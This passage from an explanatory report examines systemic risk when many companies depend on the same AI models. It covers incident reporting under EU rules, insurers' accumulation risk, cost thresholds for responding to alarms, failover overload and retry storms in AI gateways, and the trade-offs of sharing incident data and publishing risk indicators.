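The EU has a similar regime for technology suppliers to the financial sector, and authorities had designated 19 companies under it by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The EU's AI Act, which also covers other sectors, requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, but Trout and colleagues expect much of this information to reach only regulators. Reports on high-risk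 systems will probably also arrive later than planned, because in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to defer the main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Shelby noted in July that the deal still awaited formal adoption.

Anyone can monitor public incident databases, but they miss failures that nobody notices. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026, which found none caused by model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes. Drift is probably missing because it rarely produces a dramatic event to report. Counts from these databases also rise and fall with media attention, so they are a poor basis for an alarm.

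### Why insurers worry about one fault

Insurers normally rely on claims being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, and collects $15 million a year in premiums. If the claims are independent, the premiums will cover them in about 95% of years. If every claim comes from the same model fault, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but it would take about 67 years of premiums to pay for the bad year.

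Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. They found no product that covers losses building up across many customers from one model failure. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers protect themselves by excluding large outages at model providers and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars.

Insurers call this build-up accumulation risk. To measure it, Trout and colleagues propose tracking:

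- the share of AI agents that depend on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources
- which agents exchange work with one another, and how much
- the mix of model sizes and ages in use
- the losses that a set of disaster scenarios would cause, including losses expected once in 100 or 250 years

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market, although people from other insurers, universities and AI developers also contributed to the paper. The measures are sensible, but they only estimate how much a shared fault could cost and don't predict when one will occur.

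Insurance could also provide something closer to a warning. Munich Re backs the performance guarantees that companies give customers for AI systems. Leung and colleagues note that the regular reporting this requires lets the insurer identify a developing cluster of underperforming systems early. Those systems would already have failed the affected customers, but others could get some lead time.

Insurers could also use a good public indicator to share the risk with investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a defined event, such as a hurricane of a certain strength. Leung and colleagues found no accepted trigger for an AI version, because a model's outage or withdrawal may not correspond to customers' losses. They expect companies to spread their work across providers, and perhaps insure one another, before such bonds or a government guarantee appear.

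### Choosing a response

An alarm can lead to anything from a quick check to a complete shutdown. The cost rule for alarms applies at each step, with the threshold equal to the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. These figures are for an imaginary company that would lose $1 million in a failure, and each row is compared with the row above:

| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth it if the chance of failure is above |
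|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| Pause updates | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| Switch provider | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| Have people approve actions | $120,000 | $300,000 | 40% |
| Shut down | $160,000 | $200,000 | 80% |

If 15% of alarms are followed by a real failure, the company should respond to an alarm by switching providers but not by adding human approval. If there is time, it may do better to investigate first. Suppose a one-day check finds supporting evidence before 80% of real failures and after 10% of false alarms. If the check finds evidence, the chance of a failure rises from 15% to 59%, which justifies adding human approval. If it finds none, the chance falls to 4%, and the company can keep working normally while its engineers watch.

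The right response also depends on the kind of failure. Pausing updates would help against a faulty release, but a customer can pause only its own changes, and its provider may still alter the model. A pause can also delay repairs to a fault already in service. Switching providers helps little if the backup has the same weakness. The Financial Stability Board says that relying on too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage.

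If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, human approval of every action requires about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% requires about two. Reviewing fewer actions may also improve the quality of each review, since Reed and colleagues warn that people can end up approving whatever an AI system suggests without using their own judgement.

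A shutdown is practical only if the work can continue another way or safely wait. A hospital that stops using AI to write notes needs doctors who still have time to write them. Shelby recommends that firms choose a fallback in advance for every important service that depends on AI.

Some responses would have to involve many companies. Trout and colleagues point out that limits on traffic and automatic switches to smaller models mostly protect a single organisation from overload. They suggest circuit breakers that slow or isolate whole groups of agents behaving abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Somebody would need the authority to trigger the breaker, and a false alarm could stop work at many businesses at once.

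### When the response causes the next failure

A response that is sensible for one company can do damage if many companies choose it at once. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, saw a small version of this while testing a gateway, software that sends requests to several AI providers and uses a backup when one fails. They ran 100 agents against a simulated provider that briefly returned errors. The agents all waited the same length of time and retried together, which exceeded the provider's limit on every attempt, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

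As in the retry storms described earlier, the remedy was to make the agents wait longer after each failed attempt and to randomize the delay so that they no longer retried together. Pandey and Singh also recommend a circuit breaker in the gateway, which immediately rejects requests to a provider that is having problems so that they don't pile up.

Switching to a backup can also fail without an error message. When the test system was handling five conversations at once, it moved them to the backup almost perfectly. With 100, its score for preserving conversations fell to about 28%, because the backup received fragments of other people's conversations. The gateway still reported every request as successful. A company that had tested its backup only with light traffic would have concluded that it worked.

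That bug was in Pandey and Singh's own test software, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But they also describe one that users reported in LiteLLM, a popular gateway. When a provider returned errors, LiteLLM sometimes kept counting the failed requests as still in progress. Once a customer's count reached its limit, LiteLLM rejected all of that customer's new requests, even though no requests were running. Some customers could therefore remain blocked after the provider had recovered.

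These tests and bug reports don't cover many companies moving to the same backup, but simple arithmetic shows the danger. Suppose three equally large providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. If its customers divide evenly between the other two, each will run at 105%. If they all prefer the same backup, it will be overloaded once more than 43% of them arrive. Even at 90% load, a backlog would take three times as long to clear as at 70%.

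No AI outage is publicly confirmed to have had this cause, although some users suspected it when ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2026.

A shared alarm might overload a backup even when no provider has failed. If the alarm comes true 15% of the time and every customer obeys it, 85 out of 100 alarms will send a rush of traffic to the backups for no reason. Several precautions would reduce this risk:

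- Customers could wait for a random part of the available lead time before they move.
- Companies could choose different backups and reserve capacity on them in advance.
- Each company could move only its most important work.
- Gateways could spread traffic according to how much spare capacity each provider has.

The last precaution resembles the standard rerouting rules that Trout and colleagues propose. It would require providers to reveal their spare capacity, at least to the gateways, and providers may not want competitors to know it.

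### Should companies share data and publish indicators?

AI companies might detect a shared fault earlier if they shared information, as the example of the 25 banks suggests. Trout and colleagues credit aviation's industry-wide reporting systems, which protect the privacy of people who report, with improving safety. They also say that a project that pooled malpractice claims in anaesthesia helped to reduce deaths sharply.

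Companies have reasons not to share failure data, which can embarrass a provider, help its competitors or support a lawsuit. Insurers often keep claims data to themselves because it helps them set better prices. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that old data soon stops being useful for pricing, but they doubt that voluntary schemes will persuade developers to report near misses that could damage their reputations. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

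Trout and colleagues think engineers can solve the problem of anonymising the data. Customers should be easier to anonymise than large model providers, because there are thousands of customers and only a few such providers. If a report gives the total number of failures at three providers, each can subtract its own and learn the combined total of its two rivals. With only two providers, each would learn the other's figure.

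Published indicators can also help attackers. A map of which banks use which model would show where one attack could do the most harm, and a published alarm threshold is easier to evade. But if the indicators are kept secret, customers cannot judge their own risk and outsiders cannot check whether the indicators work.

Firms may also try to improve the indicator instead of reducing the risk. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms modify an outside supplier's model, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. A firm could therefore seem less dependent on its supplier just by changing the label. It could also list a backup provider that it has never tested with real traffic. Firms would be more tempted to do this if insurance prices or catastrophe bonds depended on the indicator. Regulators could make it harder by checking a random sample of reports and asking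 firms to demonstrate a switch to the backup under full load.

Companies could send detailed incident reports to a regulator or another trusted body within hours, and that body could privately alert the affected providers and customers. It could publish incident totals and measures of concentration later, when they would be less useful to attackers. It should also publish its record of alarms, including the false ones.
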